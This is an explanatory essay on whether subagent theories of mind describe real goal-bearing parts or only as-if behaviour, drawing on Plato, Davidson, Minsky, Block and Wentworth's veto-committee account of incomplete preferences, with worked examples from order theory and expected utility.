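# Subagent theories of mind: real parts or only a way of describing behaviour

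## What a subagent theory claims

According to subagent theories of mind, a mind consists of several parts, each with its own aims, and a person's behaviour results from competition or bargaining among them. Psychotherapists, neuroscientists, decision theorists and AI researchers have proposed versions of the idea. Some mean it as a description of how the mind actually works, while others mean only that people behave as if they had such parts. It is often hard to tell which a given writer means.

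A student sets an alarm for six so she can work before class. At six she switches it off and sleeps until eight.

On one description, she is a single agent with conflicting wants, to start early and to sleep. She wants the early start more at eleven at night and the sleep more at six in the morning, but the same person weighs the two wants both times.

Another description divides her brain into systems that have no aims of their own, and it leaves her aims undivided. One system regulates sleepiness, another stores the plan for the morning, and another runs practised movements such as reaching for the phone. At six she is very sleepy, the plan is slow to come to mind, and her hand moves to the phone.

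In the subagent description, her mind contains several agents. A planner wants the work done, and set the alarm because it expected opposition. A sleeper wants rest and turns the alarm off. What she does at any hour depends on which agent is in control.

All of these fit what an onlooker would see, which is an alarm that goes on at eleven and off at six.

### Three claims that sound alike

From here on, "agent" means a system that has goals and some picture of its situation, and that changes what it does when its current methods stop serving those goals. A person looking for a lost key is an agent in this sense, since they will try the car after finding their coat pockets empty. An alarm clock has a function, but it is not an agent because it doesn't switch to another way of waking its owner when its speaker breaks.

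A preference is a disposition to choose one option over another. If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options cover every pair and never form a cycle, a utility function u can summarise them. It gives each option a number so that the agent prefers A to B exactly when u(A) > u(B), and is indifferent when the numbers are equal. The student's change of mind does not by itself rule out such a function, because tiredness can be one of its inputs.

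A module is a separable working part with its own function, which need not have goals. A subagent is a part of a larger agent that is itself an agent, with its own goal. (Programmers now use the word for something more mundane. Simon Willison, in *Subagents*, describes a coding agent that dispatches a helper to do part of a large task, which saves space in the main agent's limited working memory. Nobody needs a theory to find out whether that helper exists.)

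These terms let us distinguish three claims. The as-if claim is that a system's behaviour fits a description in terms of several agents; it leaves open how the system works inside. The modular claim is that the mechanism contains separable parts whose interaction produces the behaviour. The literal claim is that those parts are agents, and that their interaction as agents causes the system's behaviour.

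The literal claim implies the modular claim, but not the reverse, and arguments for subagents most easily go wrong by overlooking this. There is plenty of evidence that the brain has specialised parts, but it supports the literal claim only if those parts have goals.

### What a part needs in order to be an agent

The literal claim requires four things of a part:

1. a goal of its own, which can differ from the goals of the other parts and of the whole person;
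2. its own information about the situation, or its own model of it;
3. a change of means when the old means fail;
4. a causal role that someone could alter separately, so that some behaviours change while others stay as they were.

The student's sleeper shows why all of them matter. Suppose she moves the phone to the far side of the room. If the sleeper is only a name for drowsiness, it will make her sleepy as before and do nothing new. If it is an agent, it should find another way to get sleep, such as a sudden conviction that the early work can wait, or a good reason the night before to leave the phone by the bed after all. But a single agent who wanted sleep would come up with the same excuses. Ingenious excuses therefore show that something in her is an agent, but not that it is only a part of her. To show that, one has to know whose information and planning went into the excuses.

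The marks of agency are also worth checking separately, because a system can have some without the others. *Decomposing Agency* splits agency into goals, the capacity to carry things out, situational awareness and planning, and gives management consulting as an existing example of this separation. A consultant can draw up a detailed plan for a goal that only the client has. A brain region might likewise plan for a goal that belongs to the person and not to the region.

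Each of these marks comes in degrees. A thermostat has something like a goal, one item of information and one way of acting. As *Notes on Compositional Agency* interprets him, the biologist Michael Levin holds that no strict line divides agents from other things, and that a system that scores x for agency consists of subsystems that score only slightly less. The same notes report a much stricter suggestion from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that a part counts as a subagent only if it has situational awareness. This means that it responds strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its purposes.

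The strength of the literal claim depends on what counts as an agent. If the bar is low enough, every human body is full of subagents, since it contains circuits that hold temperature and blood sugar steady, and the claim is true but uninteresting. With Ngo's bar, it becomes a bold claim that could well be false. Most people who find the subagent picture exciting seem to want the bold claim, but much of the evidence would establish only the uninteresting one. For example, a participant in one online discussion argued that the brain's processes qualify as agents in most senses of the word because they run in parallel and push their states into a shared channel whenever a threshold is crossed. But a smoke detector wired to a fire station also runs all the time and sends a message at a threshold, so running in parallel shows that the processes are modules without showing that they are agents.

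"Competing" means more than having separate goals, since two parts could each have a goal and never get in each other's way. For parts with goals to compete, their goals must conflict over something both need, such as the next movement of the body, and the outcome must depend on what each part does. Bargaining further requires each part to have some idea of what the other will accept. Competition can also occur without agents. Two signals may race towards a threshold, with the faster one setting off the movement, and neither needs to have a goal.

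### Why behaviour does not fix the architecture

The best-known argument that behaviour, however closely observed, leaves open how a mind works inside comes from the philosopher Ned Block. His *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) attacks the view that intelligence is simply a capacity to behave in a certain way. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Block targets a refined version of the test, on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

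Block then described a machine that has this capacity. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. A very large team of programmers goes through all of them and records every one in which at least one party's contributions make sense. To keep the replies convincing, the team imagines how a particular person would reply. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue for the full hour, whatever the judge types. Yet it has, in Block's words, "the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers did all the thinking behind its replies before the conversation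 began.

Block argued that his machine only has to be logically possible to serve as a counterexample, because the view he was attacking concerns the concept of intelligence. This was his reply to the obvious objection that nobody could build it. He calculated that if 10¹⁵ twenty-word sentences make sense and an hour's conversation uses a hundred of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, rejects Block's diagnosis on other grounds, arguing that the verdict on the machine's intelligence depends on its linguistic behaviour, not on the nature of its inner processes.

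That dispute is about what intelligence requires, but the question about subagents depends only on whether different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A less extravagant example of Block's shows this better. He imagines Martians who are behaviourally indistinguishable from humans. Psychologists from the two species compare notes and find that the underlying mechanisms differ, as though two teams of engineers had made different design choices. One design might store information as English sentences and reason with rules for English. Another might first translate everything into an artificial language, which adds a step but makes the rules of reasoning simpler. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent, and that seems right.

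A different design choice would give one species a single evaluator that weighs work against sleep, and the other species two evaluators, each with its own aim and model of the morning, plus a rule for settling disputes between them. Nothing obvious prevents a brain from having either design, and with suitable settings both species turn off the alarm at six. The as-if claim would then be true of both species, but the literal claim would be true only of the one with two evaluators.

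The literal claim is that agents interacting now cause the behaviour, so a pattern left behind by an old negotiation doesn't count. Suppose a committee of programmers had argued over every line of Block's table, some favouring work and others sleep. The finished table would be full of compromises, but it would contain no agents negotiating with each other.

### Wentworth's distinction, and the challenge it leaves

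The distinction between behaving like several agents and containing them came up directly in *Why Subagents?*, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 August 2019. He argued that a committee whose members each have a veto can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, even preferences with gaps in them. He took this as a theoretical basis for the idea that humans have many internal subagents in constant negotiation.

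A commenter questioned that last step, worrying that theorems of this sort may prove too much. If everything can count as having a utility function, there is little point in talking about utility functions, and the same might now be true of subagents. The commenter thought people who put forward subagent theories of mind surely meant something more substantial than that the mind has incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good.

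Wentworth's reply had two parts. The first denied that everything has a utility function, using a comparison from physics. Moving an electron between two points in an electric field takes the same energy along every path, so physicists can summarise the field with a single number at each point. Most mathematically possible fields lack this property. Preferences without cycles are a similar special case, so the as-if claim does rule out some behaviour, such as paying to trade in a circle.

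In the second part, Wentworth conceded the commenter's main point. He wrote that people who hold subagent theories think the brain is actually implemented with subagents, and does not merely behave as if it were. He called this a variant of the question of behaviour versus architecture, and connected the two only by conjecturing that evolution would rarely produce the behaviour without the architecture. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he withdrew the post's claim that incomplete preferences do not disadvantage an agent, but the distinction between behaviour and architecture does not depend on that claim.

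Another commenter under the 2019 post showed that the inference also fails in the opposite direction, because two subagents can look like a single agent. Suppose a person has one part that cares about work and another that cares about friendship, and only the friendship part retaliates when it is deprived. If the person has work but no friends, the friendship part sabotages the work until the person burns out. The person then moves on to friendship, and from there to having both. An observer who recorded only these moves would see one agent with odd tastes and a complete ranking, with work alone at the bottom, then burnout, then friendship, then both. The commenter concluded that claims about subagents are really claims about internal dynamics, and Wentworth agreed that the way the parts interact matters most.

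In a separate discussion of Internal Family Systems, a psychotherapy in which clients talk to their "parts", one participant could not say what it would mean for humans to have subagents rather than behave exactly as if they did, and knew of no empirical finding that would distinguish the two. Another agreed that nobody should expect such a finding, and preferred to ask only whether people behave as if they had subagents. A sceptic found even that question problematic, because one can explain any behaviour by postulating a part that wants it, whereas a simpler theory, such as a specific learned rule, excludes more behaviours and is therefore more informative.

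The sceptic's complaint is serious, and it applies to the literal claim as well. Still, the claim that no finding could settle the question is weaker than it looks. If "exactly as if" covers everything a person might ever do, watching what people do will not help, but findings can also come from inside the system. Block relied on such findings to explain how we can know that humans are not lookup tables. Experiments on how people process information, though crude, gave overwhelming evidence against the idea. Wentworth's own post describes an imagined future AI that takes a complete scan of a human brain's connections and computes the preferences embedded there. It might find one general optimiser, or several with different utilities that negotiate, and Wentworth bet that the second would be closer to the truth.

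Without such a scan, an experimenter can change one internal part and observe which behaviours change. It would be much stronger evidence for subagents if one intervention ruined the student's ability to plan her work but left her as inventive as ever at avoiding the alarm, and another did the reverse. If a single planner served both wants, damaging it should impair both abilities. Removing her sleepiness would prove little, because her excuses for staying in bed would stop on either account.

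## The argument from inner conflict to separate parts

Nobody in ancient Athens could intervene on one part of a mind, but Plato thought that ordinary inner conflict was enough to show that a mind has parts. In Book IV of the *Republic*, Socrates asks whether people learn, get angry and crave food with one and the same thing in them or with three different things. His answer depends on a thirsty person who refuses to drink. Simplified, the argument runs:

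1. One thing cannot do or undergo opposites in the same respect, in relation to the same thing, at the same time.
2. Wanting something and refusing it are opposites.
3. Thirst is a want for drink as such, not for good drink or hot drink.
4. Some people are thirsty and, at the same moment, refuse to drink.
5. So what wants and what refuses in them are not one thing, and the soul has more than one part.

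Socrates attributes the refusal to reason, because it comes from calculation, and the thirst to appetite, which drags the person towards drink like a beast. He later adds spirit, the source of anger. His evidence is the story of Leontius, who wants to stare at the corpses of some executed men, turns away in disgust, covers his face for a while, and finally runs up to them, cursing his own eyes.

### Does the argument work?

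The opening premise, which scholars often call the principle of opposites, is less obvious than it looks, because it depends on what counts as a different respect. A man who stands still while moving his hands seems to be both at rest and in motion, but Socrates replies that one part of him rests and another moves. A spinning top is a harder case, since the whole top seems to spin while staying in place. Socrates again distinguishes parts, saying that the axis stands still and the circumference goes round. But A. W. Price (2008), in *Are Plato's Soul-Parts Psychological Subjects?*, points out that this answer fails for a spinning ring, whose axis runs through the hole and is not part of the ring. All of the ring rotates and none of it travels anywhere, which is not a contradiction because rotating and travelling are different kinds of motion. So a thing can satisfy the principle without having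 parts, as long as the opposites belong to it in different respects.

A similar reply might work for the thirsty person. Perhaps she wants the drink because it is wet and refuses it because it is bad for her. The want and the refusal then concern different features of the drink, so the conflict doesn't require separate parts. Plato seems to have seen this danger, which is why he insists that thirst is for drink and nothing more specific. Duncombe defends Plato on this basis in *The Role of Relatives in Plato's Partition Argument*. On this reading, Plato treats wanting as relational in the way that "larger" is, and each relation holds only to its own proper object. Thirst as such relates only to drink as such, and so does its opposite, which Duncombe names dipsophobia, so the two have the same object. This answers the objection, but it fits Plato's example badly. His thirsty man refuses as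 a result of calculation, presumably about what the drink will do to him, and not because he has an aversion to drink as such.

Without such a defence, the argument may also produce too many parts. Suppose appetite wants a hot drink and dislikes sweetness, and someone offers a cup that is both hot and sweet. Appetite now wants and rejects the same cup, so by the same reasoning it must have two parts of its own, and the division has no obvious end. Duncombe thinks his account blocks this as well. Christopher Bobonich takes the parts very seriously, but in *Agency in Plato's Republic* he concedes that no interpretation he knows of keeps them from splitting further in every case.

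The most damaging worry is about the word "opposites". Alasdair MacIntyre objected in 1966 that anybody can have both a desire to drink and a desire not to drink, even though nobody can satisfy both. Similarly, a traveller can hold tickets for two trains that leave at the same moment, though she can't take both. Unlike moving and standing still in a single body, two incompatible desires don't obviously exclude each other in a single mind.

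In *Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV*, Barry and Nally try to save Plato's argument by treating a desire as a disposition to act. Other things being equal, someone who wants to drink will drink when she can, and someone who wants not to drink will abstain. A soul without parts that had both desires and the chance to act on either would both drink and abstain, which is impossible.

The obvious objection is that other things are not equal, because each desire interferes with the other and the stronger one wins. Barry and Nally answer that one can form a complete idea of a merely thirsty soul without mentioning calculation. They therefore treat the desire not to drink as outside interference, like a hurricane that stops a marathon runner, and set it aside. They admit that they have not defended the underlying assumption that capacities people can conceive separately also exist separately.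 But that assumption already contains most of the conclusion. One can think about a stone's weight without thinking about its temperature, and it doesn't follow that the stone has a heavy part and a warm part.

Plato compares the conflict to an archer who pushes the bow away with one hand and draws it in with the other. The comparison supports his argument less than it seems to. Barry and Nally describe a simple body that stays still because one force pushes it while an equal force pulls it, which involves no contradiction. If desires are like these forces, an undivided mind could have conflicting desires. The forces would still have to come from somewhere, so conflict is decent evidence for more than one source of motivation. It does not show whether those sources are agents, and Plato's interpreters disagree about whether he thought they were.

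### What Plato's parts are

On the strong reading, which Bobonich defends, each part is a psychological subject that has beliefs and desires in the way we ordinarily suppose a whole person does. On the weak reading, which Price favours, the parts are aspects of one person, each associated with a group of related desires and beliefs. The person herself is thirsty, in respect of her appetite. Hendrik Lorenz takes a position between the two. He agrees with Bobonich that the parts themselves have the desires, but he thinks that a person composed of such parts is still one thing, and he denies that appetite can reason from ends to means.

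Plato's text doesn't settle whether the parts of the soul are themselves agents. Socrates sometimes says that something in the soul tells the person to drink, and sometimes that the soul calculates with one thing and thirsts with another. Price thinks Plato cared about the force of the parts and not about this question, and writes that "Plato's soul-parts are certainly agencies; more doubtful is whether they are agents."

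The disagreement about means and ends matters most for the literal claim, because an agent must be able to change its means. The test case is a smoker who has decided to quit because her reason judges it best not to smoke, but who still wants to go to the shop for cigarettes. The question is which part of her wants to go to the shop. Lorenz attributes to appetite only the desire to smoke and a representation of the whole sequence of going to the shop, buying a pack and smoking. On this account, appetite doesn't grasp that going to the shop is a means to smoking.

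Bobonich objects that a remembered sequence can't explain how flexibly the smoker behaves. She stays at home if she knows the shop is closed. She doesn't fly across the country to an airport gift shop where she once bought cigarettes, although she remembers doing that too. If the shop is about to close and walking would take too long, she may drive there for the first time. He concludes that appetite must have beliefs about means and ends.

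These are good objections to Lorenz, but they show only that something in the person plans, just as the student's excuses for staying in bed did. Price mentions another possibility, that appetite temporarily wins reason over, giving it a passing desire to go shopping. Bobonich rules this out because reason would then both want and oppose the trip, and so would have to split. But it would have to split only if the principle of opposites applies to desires. Anyone who doubts that it does can suppose that the smoker has a single planner that serves her craving as readily as her resolution.

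Price's main argument against separate subjects is that Plato's parts have no privacy. Reason is aware of what appetite wants without appetite having to tell it. In the *Phaedrus*, where Plato pictures the soul as a charioteer with two horses, all three share the same perceptions. Price asks why, if they were three subjects, a man's mental life isn't like that of conjoined triplets. He allows that some mechanism in the body might copy the contents of each part into the others, but he wonders what anyone gains by positing distinct subjects whose states interact just as the states of one subject would. Defenders of any subagent theory need to answer that question, and it isn't enough to say that the theory describes the conflict vividly.

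Brown, in *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic*, thinks Price gives up on separate parts too early. Brown takes the parts to be distinct causal sources, which Plato describes in agent-like terms, and holds that they make up one soul much as planks make up a ship, by being arranged so that the whole can do its work. In this arrangement, the parts share a limited supply of desire. Plato compares it to a stream, which runs weaker in one channel when someone diverts water into another. If a woman's ambition grows, her appetite weakens, but her neighbour's doesn't change. This is an attractive account of how parts of one mind differ from two people. It also explains how the parts could compete, though competition alone doesn't make them agents.

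### Davidson's causes that are not reasons

The American philosopher Donald Davidson reached the idea of a divided mind through a different argument. His *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982) starts from the idea that we explain an action by giving the agent's reason for it, which both causes the action and makes sense of it. Irrational action seems hard to explain this way. An explanation that makes complete sense of what the person did removes the irrationality, while behaviour caused by a blind force, such as a blow to the head, is neither rational nor irrational. Davidson therefore needed a mental cause that is not a reason for what it causes.

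One person's mental state often causes another person's without being a reason for it. Henden's *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind* discusses at length Davidson's example of someone who wants a neighbour to come into his garden and grows a beautiful flower there. The neighbour craves a closer look and walks in. The gardener's wish caused her craving but was no reason for it, and she may not know about the wish. Davidson proposed that something similar can happen within one person, when a state in one part of the mind affects a state in another.

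Suppose that at six in the morning the student still judges that, all things considered, she should get up. Her desire for sleep is a reason to stay in bed, though her other reasons outweigh it. According to Amen's reconstruction of Davidson's account in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, the desire also overrides a principle she accepts, that one should do what one judges best all things considered. But wanting to sleep is no reason to think that principle wrong. On this account, the desire and the principle must therefore belong to different parts of her mind, which act on each other as physical forces do.

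Such a part is only a structure of beliefs, desires and memories that fit together well enough to produce an action. There is a boundary between parts wherever a mental cause produces an irrational effect. A mental cause can fail to be a reason without requiring a boundary. For example, humming a tune may bring back a forgotten name, which is not irrational. As Henden reads Davidson, a part might exist only for as long as the person takes to act. Davidson did say that the parts resemble people in some respects, but he denied that a division needs a little agent inside it. Amen goes further and treats the partition as a metaphor that interpreters need to make sense of irrational people, which makes it hardly a claim about the mechanism.

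Even so modest a partition has drawn several objections:

- Henden argues that the garden example needs only a longer causal chain. The gardener's wish works indirectly, by way of the flower. In the same way, the student's desire keeps her in bed indirectly, by making her ignore her principle, and both the desire and the principle can sit in one undivided mind.
- If a part is by definition whatever produces an irrational effect, then saying that a part made her stay in bed only redescribes what she did. Henden sees no difference between this and saying that her strongest motive parted company with her better judgement.
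- Masako Ota (2005), in a Japanese paper on explaining irrational beliefs, objects that the partition conflicts with Davidson's own holism, on which a belief is the belief it is only through its place among the person's other attitudes.
- John Heil offers a simpler story, in which a desire just has more force than the person thinks it deserves.

Amen defends Davidson against Heil. He argues that an undivided person who acted against a principle she held would be accepting an open contradiction, and Davidson thought we could never soundly interpret a person as believing both p and not-p. The argument depends on Davidson's further view that an intention is itself an unqualified judgement that something is desirable. Readers who think people can intend one thing while judging another better will find no contradiction to explain, and Heil's account looks sufficient for them.

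Henden adds some familiar mechanisms that could give a desire this extra force. The warmth of the bed may hold the student's attention. A nearby reward may seem more valuable to her than a distant one, as in some economic models of self-control. Or she may find the inner conflict unpleasant and try to end it by telling herself that one late morning won't matter. None of these mechanisms requires a second part of the mind, let alone a second agent.

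### The little person inside

David Pears made a much stronger claim than Davidson. He held that the parts are rational centres of agency, which plan and manoeuvre against each other. The student's sleeper would keep her in bed by distracting her from her reasons for getting up, or by inventing reasons to stay. This is the literal claim, and it faces an old objection about homunculi, or little people inside the head. The theory is meant to explain how a person with beliefs, aims and some cunning comes to act, but it does so by positing a smaller person who has them too. If the sleeper needs a still smaller person to choose its excuse, the explanation never ends, and if it can manage without one, perhaps the student could have too. According to Henden, critics pressed this objection against Pears in particular, with Sebastian Gardner complaining that rational parts recur inside the irrational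 part, and Mark Johnston that irrational parts recur inside the rational one.

Daniel Dennett answered the general complaint in *Brainstorms* (1978). He argued that homunculi are harmful only if they have all the talents they are meant to explain. A theorist may divide a person into a committee whose members are each less clever than the person, then divide each member into a committee of duller members, and continue until the members only have to answer yes or no, which a machine can do. Programmers break tasks into subroutines in much the same way, without creating an infinite regress.

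Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, built a theory of mind on this pattern in *The Society of Mind* (1986). One of his main examples is a child stacking blocks. An agent called Builder makes towers with the help of Begin, which chooses a spot, Add, which puts on another block, and End, which decides when the tower is high enough. Add in turn relies on Find, Get and Put, which use agents that see, grasp, move and let go. Builder and all the agents under it can together make a tower, but Builder alone only switches other agents on and off. Minsky thought that a mind consists entirely of parts like this, each so simple that it needs no mind of its own.

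This stops the regress but weakens the case for literal subagents. The simpler a part is, the more it helps to explain the person, but the less reason there is to call it an agent. Most of Minsky's agents are modules, despite the name. Grasp, for example, closes the hand, but it has no representation of the tower and can't switch to using the teeth if the hand is stuck.

The homunculus objection doesn't rule out subagents. Dennett's divisions have to end in parts without minds, but some of the intermediate parts may be agents, as an army divides into soldiers and a soldier into cells. A mind could in principle contain a planner and a sleeper, each simpler than the student but still able to change how it pursues its goal, with only mindless machinery below them. But anyone who proposes such a part has to say which of the person's abilities it has and which it lacks.

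Minsky was once trying to concentrate on a problem but getting sleepy, so he imagined that a rival, whom he called Professor Challenger, was about to solve it first. The anger kept him working for a while, although the problem did not interest Challenger. In Minsky's terms, Work exploited Anger to hold off Sleep because it could not turn Sleep off directly. This sounds like a part of the mind finding a new means when the usual one fails. But someone had to know that the thought of Challenger winning would be infuriating, and Minsky, the whole person, certainly knew it. If Work also knew it and chose the fantasy for that reason, then Work is a fairly sophisticated agent that itself needs explaining. Minsky made the more modest suggestion that one part can exploit another without understanding how it works. On that account, Work may have only a learned habit of calling up a rival when sleep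 threatens, which would not make it an agent.

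## How a committee with vetoes represents incomplete preferences

Wentworth's argument for subagents starts from the fact that people sometimes won't trade one thing for another in either direction. Someone eating a pepperoni pizza declines to swap it for a mushroom one, and on another evening declines to swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. They need not feel torn on either occasion, so the argument doesn't depend on the kind of inner conflict Plato and Minsky described. *Why Subagents?* shows that a committee whose members each have a veto would make the same choices, and mathematical results from the 1930s and 1940s guarantee that such a committee exists for a very large class of preferences.

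### Gaps and ties

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it prefers the first, prefers the second or is indifferent. They are incomplete if, for some pair, none of these holds. Incompleteness is easy to confuse with indifference, since in both cases the agent prefers neither option. We can tell them apart by improving one option slightly and checking whether the agent then prefers it, as an indifferent agent would.

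The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with an example from Joseph Raz. A person is choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and neither seems better to her. If she were indifferent, she would have to prefer a slightly better legal career to the clarinet. In symbols, if A is as good as B and A+ is better than A, then A+ is better than B. But a slightly larger salary at the law firm may well leave her still undecided, in which case she was never indifferent. Ruth Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument. The version for preferences is older. R. Duncan Luce published one in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

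Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, points out that anyone who has to choose will choose something, and will then either accept or refuse a small bribe to reverse the choice. If she refuses, an observer who identifies preference with choice will say that she preferred what she took. To detect the gap by applying the test to behaviour, the observer has to watch her from both starting points. She turns down music plus a small bonus when she has the legal career, and law plus a small bonus when she has the musical career.

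This habit of staying put is a further assumption, since someone with no preference between two options could also toss a coin or take the latest one offered. Bewley calls the habit inertia and argues that rationality permits it but doesn't require it. Wentworth assumes it by treating a missing preference as a preference for keeping what one has. A committee with vetoes therefore represents both incomplete preferences and inertia.

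### The pizza committee

Wentworth's agent chooses among four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. It prefers any topping to plain cheese, and both toppings to either alone. It doesn't rank pepperoni against mushroom, and keeps whichever it has.

No ordinary utility function fits this agent. If pepperoni and mushroom had equal utilities, a small bonus would make it switch, and if they had unequal ones, it would swap the lower for the higher. One can still number the pizzas without contradicting any of the agent's preferences, for example cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both 3. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. But exchanging the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom works equally well, and either numbering, treated as an ordinary utility function, predicts a swap that the agent refuses.

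Two numbers per pizza do better. Suppose one committee member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms:

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a swap if it makes at least one member better off and neither worse off. It always accepts an extra topping. Swapping pepperoni for mushroom lowers the first member's utility from 1 to 0, so that member vetoes it, and the second member vetoes the reverse swap. Adding a dollar to either swap doesn't change the veto, provided each member values their favourite topping at more than a dollar. The committee therefore has a real gap in its preferences by the small-improvement test, and it makes the same choices as the single agent.

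### Why a committee always exists

The pizza example is no accident. Take any finite set of options and any strict preference among them that is transitive and never ranks an option above itself. Then there is a set of complete rankings such that

x is preferred to y if and only if x is above y in every ranking in the set.

Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, proved this for infinite sets as well, using a result that Edward Szpilrajn had published in 1930. For finite sets the proof is short:

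1. Pick two unranked options, a and b, and add a preference for a over b. This creates a cycle only if the agent already preferred b to a, and it didn't.
2. Turn the result into a complete ranking. Put first some option to which no other is preferred, then do the same with the options that remain, until none are left. The ranking respects every original preference and has a above b.
3. Repeat both steps with b above a.
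4. Do all this for every unranked pair, and put all the resulting rankings on the committee.

Every member of the committee shares each preference the agent has. If the agent leaves two options unranked, at least two members disagree about them, so one vetoes switching from the first to the second and another vetoes the reverse. A single ranking is enough to represent an agent whose preferences have no such gaps.

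This recipe puts two members on the committee for each unranked pair, usually far more than necessary. Dushnik and Miller defined the dimension of an ordering, now often called its order dimension, as the smallest number of complete rankings needed to represent it. For the pizza agent, that number is two.

They also showed that for every number n, some preferences need exactly n members. Pizza toppings can illustrate their construction. Suppose the menu now includes olives as well as pepperoni and mushrooms, and the agent always accepts an extra topping and never gives one up. It can't rank a pizza with only olives against one with everything except olives, so some member must prefer the olives alone. Similarly, some member must prefer mushrooms alone to everything except mushrooms. These can't be the same member, because that member would rank olives alone above pepperoni with mushrooms,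 which is above mushrooms alone, which is above pepperoni with olives, which is above olives alone, completing a circle. The same argument applies to any two toppings, so three toppings need three members, and n toppings need n. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Dimension of a partially ordered set* gives an upper limit, reporting T. Hiraguchi's proof that the number of members needed never exceeds the size of the largest group of mutually unranked options.

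Wentworth's condition on preferences is that they contain no cycles, which sounds weaker than transitivity. But he draws preferences as arrows and counts B as preferred to A whenever a path of arrows leads from A to B, which makes preferences transitive by definition. Suppose an agent will swap A for B, and B for C, but won't swap A for C directly. There is no cycle here, yet no committee with vetoes behaves this way, because a member who accepts each swap also accepts the two combined. The committee matches what the agent can reach through a series of trades, which may differ from the trades it will make directly.

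"Committee" is Wentworth's word. Dushnik and Miller wrote only about orderings, and their theorem also applies to things that have no preferences. On a building site, the wiring and the plumbing must both come after the walls and before the plaster, but either can come first. Two complete schedules, one with the wiring first and one with the plumbing first, agree on exactly the required order. The required order therefore has dimension two, but that doesn't imply that two people are in charge of the site.

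### Gambles

Most real choices involve risk, so the theory also needs a version for lotteries, which are options that yield prizes with known probabilities. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed one that kept a single utility function. Like Wentworth's weak utility, this function only has to agree with the preferences a person has, so you can't tell from it which preferences are missing.

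Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, replaced the single function with a set U of them. A person likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q

if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the average of u over the prizes, weighted by their probabilities in p. The representation exists whenever the preferences are transitive and meet two further conditions. Independence means that mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the comparison unchanged. Continuity means that a comparison that holds all along a converging series of lotteries also holds at the limit. The set of prizes must also be compact, a technical condition that every finite list of prizes satisfies.

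An example from Aumann shows how the set works. Someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea. With the odds reversed he prefers the gamble, but he won't say exactly where he would switch. Suppose coffee has a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1. One committee member values cocoa at 0.3 and another at 0.7. When the chance of tea is 25%, both prefer the cocoa, and when it is 75%, both prefer the gamble. At 50% they disagree, so the person has no preference.

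The committee reproduces his preferences, but its two members are just two ways of making one rough taste precise. It would be odd to think that something inside him values cocoa at exactly 0.3.

### Who is on the committee?

Even someone who does believe in the members can't always discover who they are. Suppose an agent has three options, a, b and c, ranks none of them against any other, and always keeps what it has. Write each ranking with the best option first. Then each of these two-member committees gives the right behaviour:

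- {abc, cba}
- {bac, cab}
- {acb, bca}

In each committee, the two members rank the options in opposite orders, so one or the other vetoes every trade. But the members' favourites differ from committee to committee. In the first they are a and c, and both members put b in the middle. In the second they are b and c, and in the third they are a and b. If the options are careers in law, music and teaching, one theorist could report a lawyer and a teacher inside the person, while another reported a musician and a teacher. No choice among the three careers could show either theorist to be wrong. A committee of all six possible rankings would fit as well, so the choices don't determine the number of members either.

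An experimenter could distinguish these two committees, which looked identical before, by offering them gambles. Suppose each member values its first choice at 2, its second at 1 and its third at 0, and the committee must choose between b for certain and an even chance of a or c. In the first committee, both members value b at 1 and the gamble at 1, so the committee is indifferent, and a small bonus added to either option would settle the choice. In the second committee, one member values b at 2 and the gamble at 0.5, while the other values b at 0 and the gamble at 1.5. They are deadlocked, and a small bonus would not change that.

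But even a complete record of someone's choices among gambles, which tightly limits what the committee's members can want, doesn't reveal how many members there are. Dubra and colleagues proved that two sets of utility functions give the same preferences over lotteries exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone, once all constant functions are included. So one can stretch a member's utility scale, shift it up or down, or add a member whose utilities are a weighted sum of the existing members' utilities, and no choice will change. The added member never vetoes anything that all the others would accept.

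A person's choices may not determine the voting rule either. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) studies a broader class of preferences, some of them intransitive, that can be described using several "selves", each with a set of probability estimates. On one description, a self approves an option only if all its estimates favour it, and the person accepts the option if any self approves. On another, a self approves if any of its estimates favours the option, and the person accepts it only if all the selves approve. Every preference in the class fits both descriptions, though generally with different sets of estimates. In a simple case, a majority of three advisers is in favour exactly when some pair both say yes, and also exactly when every pair includes at least one who says yes. Even if a person did contain selves, their choices might not show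 whether those selves needed unanimity.

### Gaps that need no subagents

Several ordinary things can leave a single agent with gaps.

The first is missing information. In Bewley's theory, a person can have one utility function and many probability distributions, and prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. Suppose an investor can bet $100 at even odds that a new product will succeed, and knows only that its chance of success is between 40% and 60%. She declines because at 40% the bet loses $20 on average. She also declines the opposite bet, because at 60% it loses $20 on average. An extra $5 for taking either bet doesn't change her mind, but it would if she were sure that the chance was exactly 50%.

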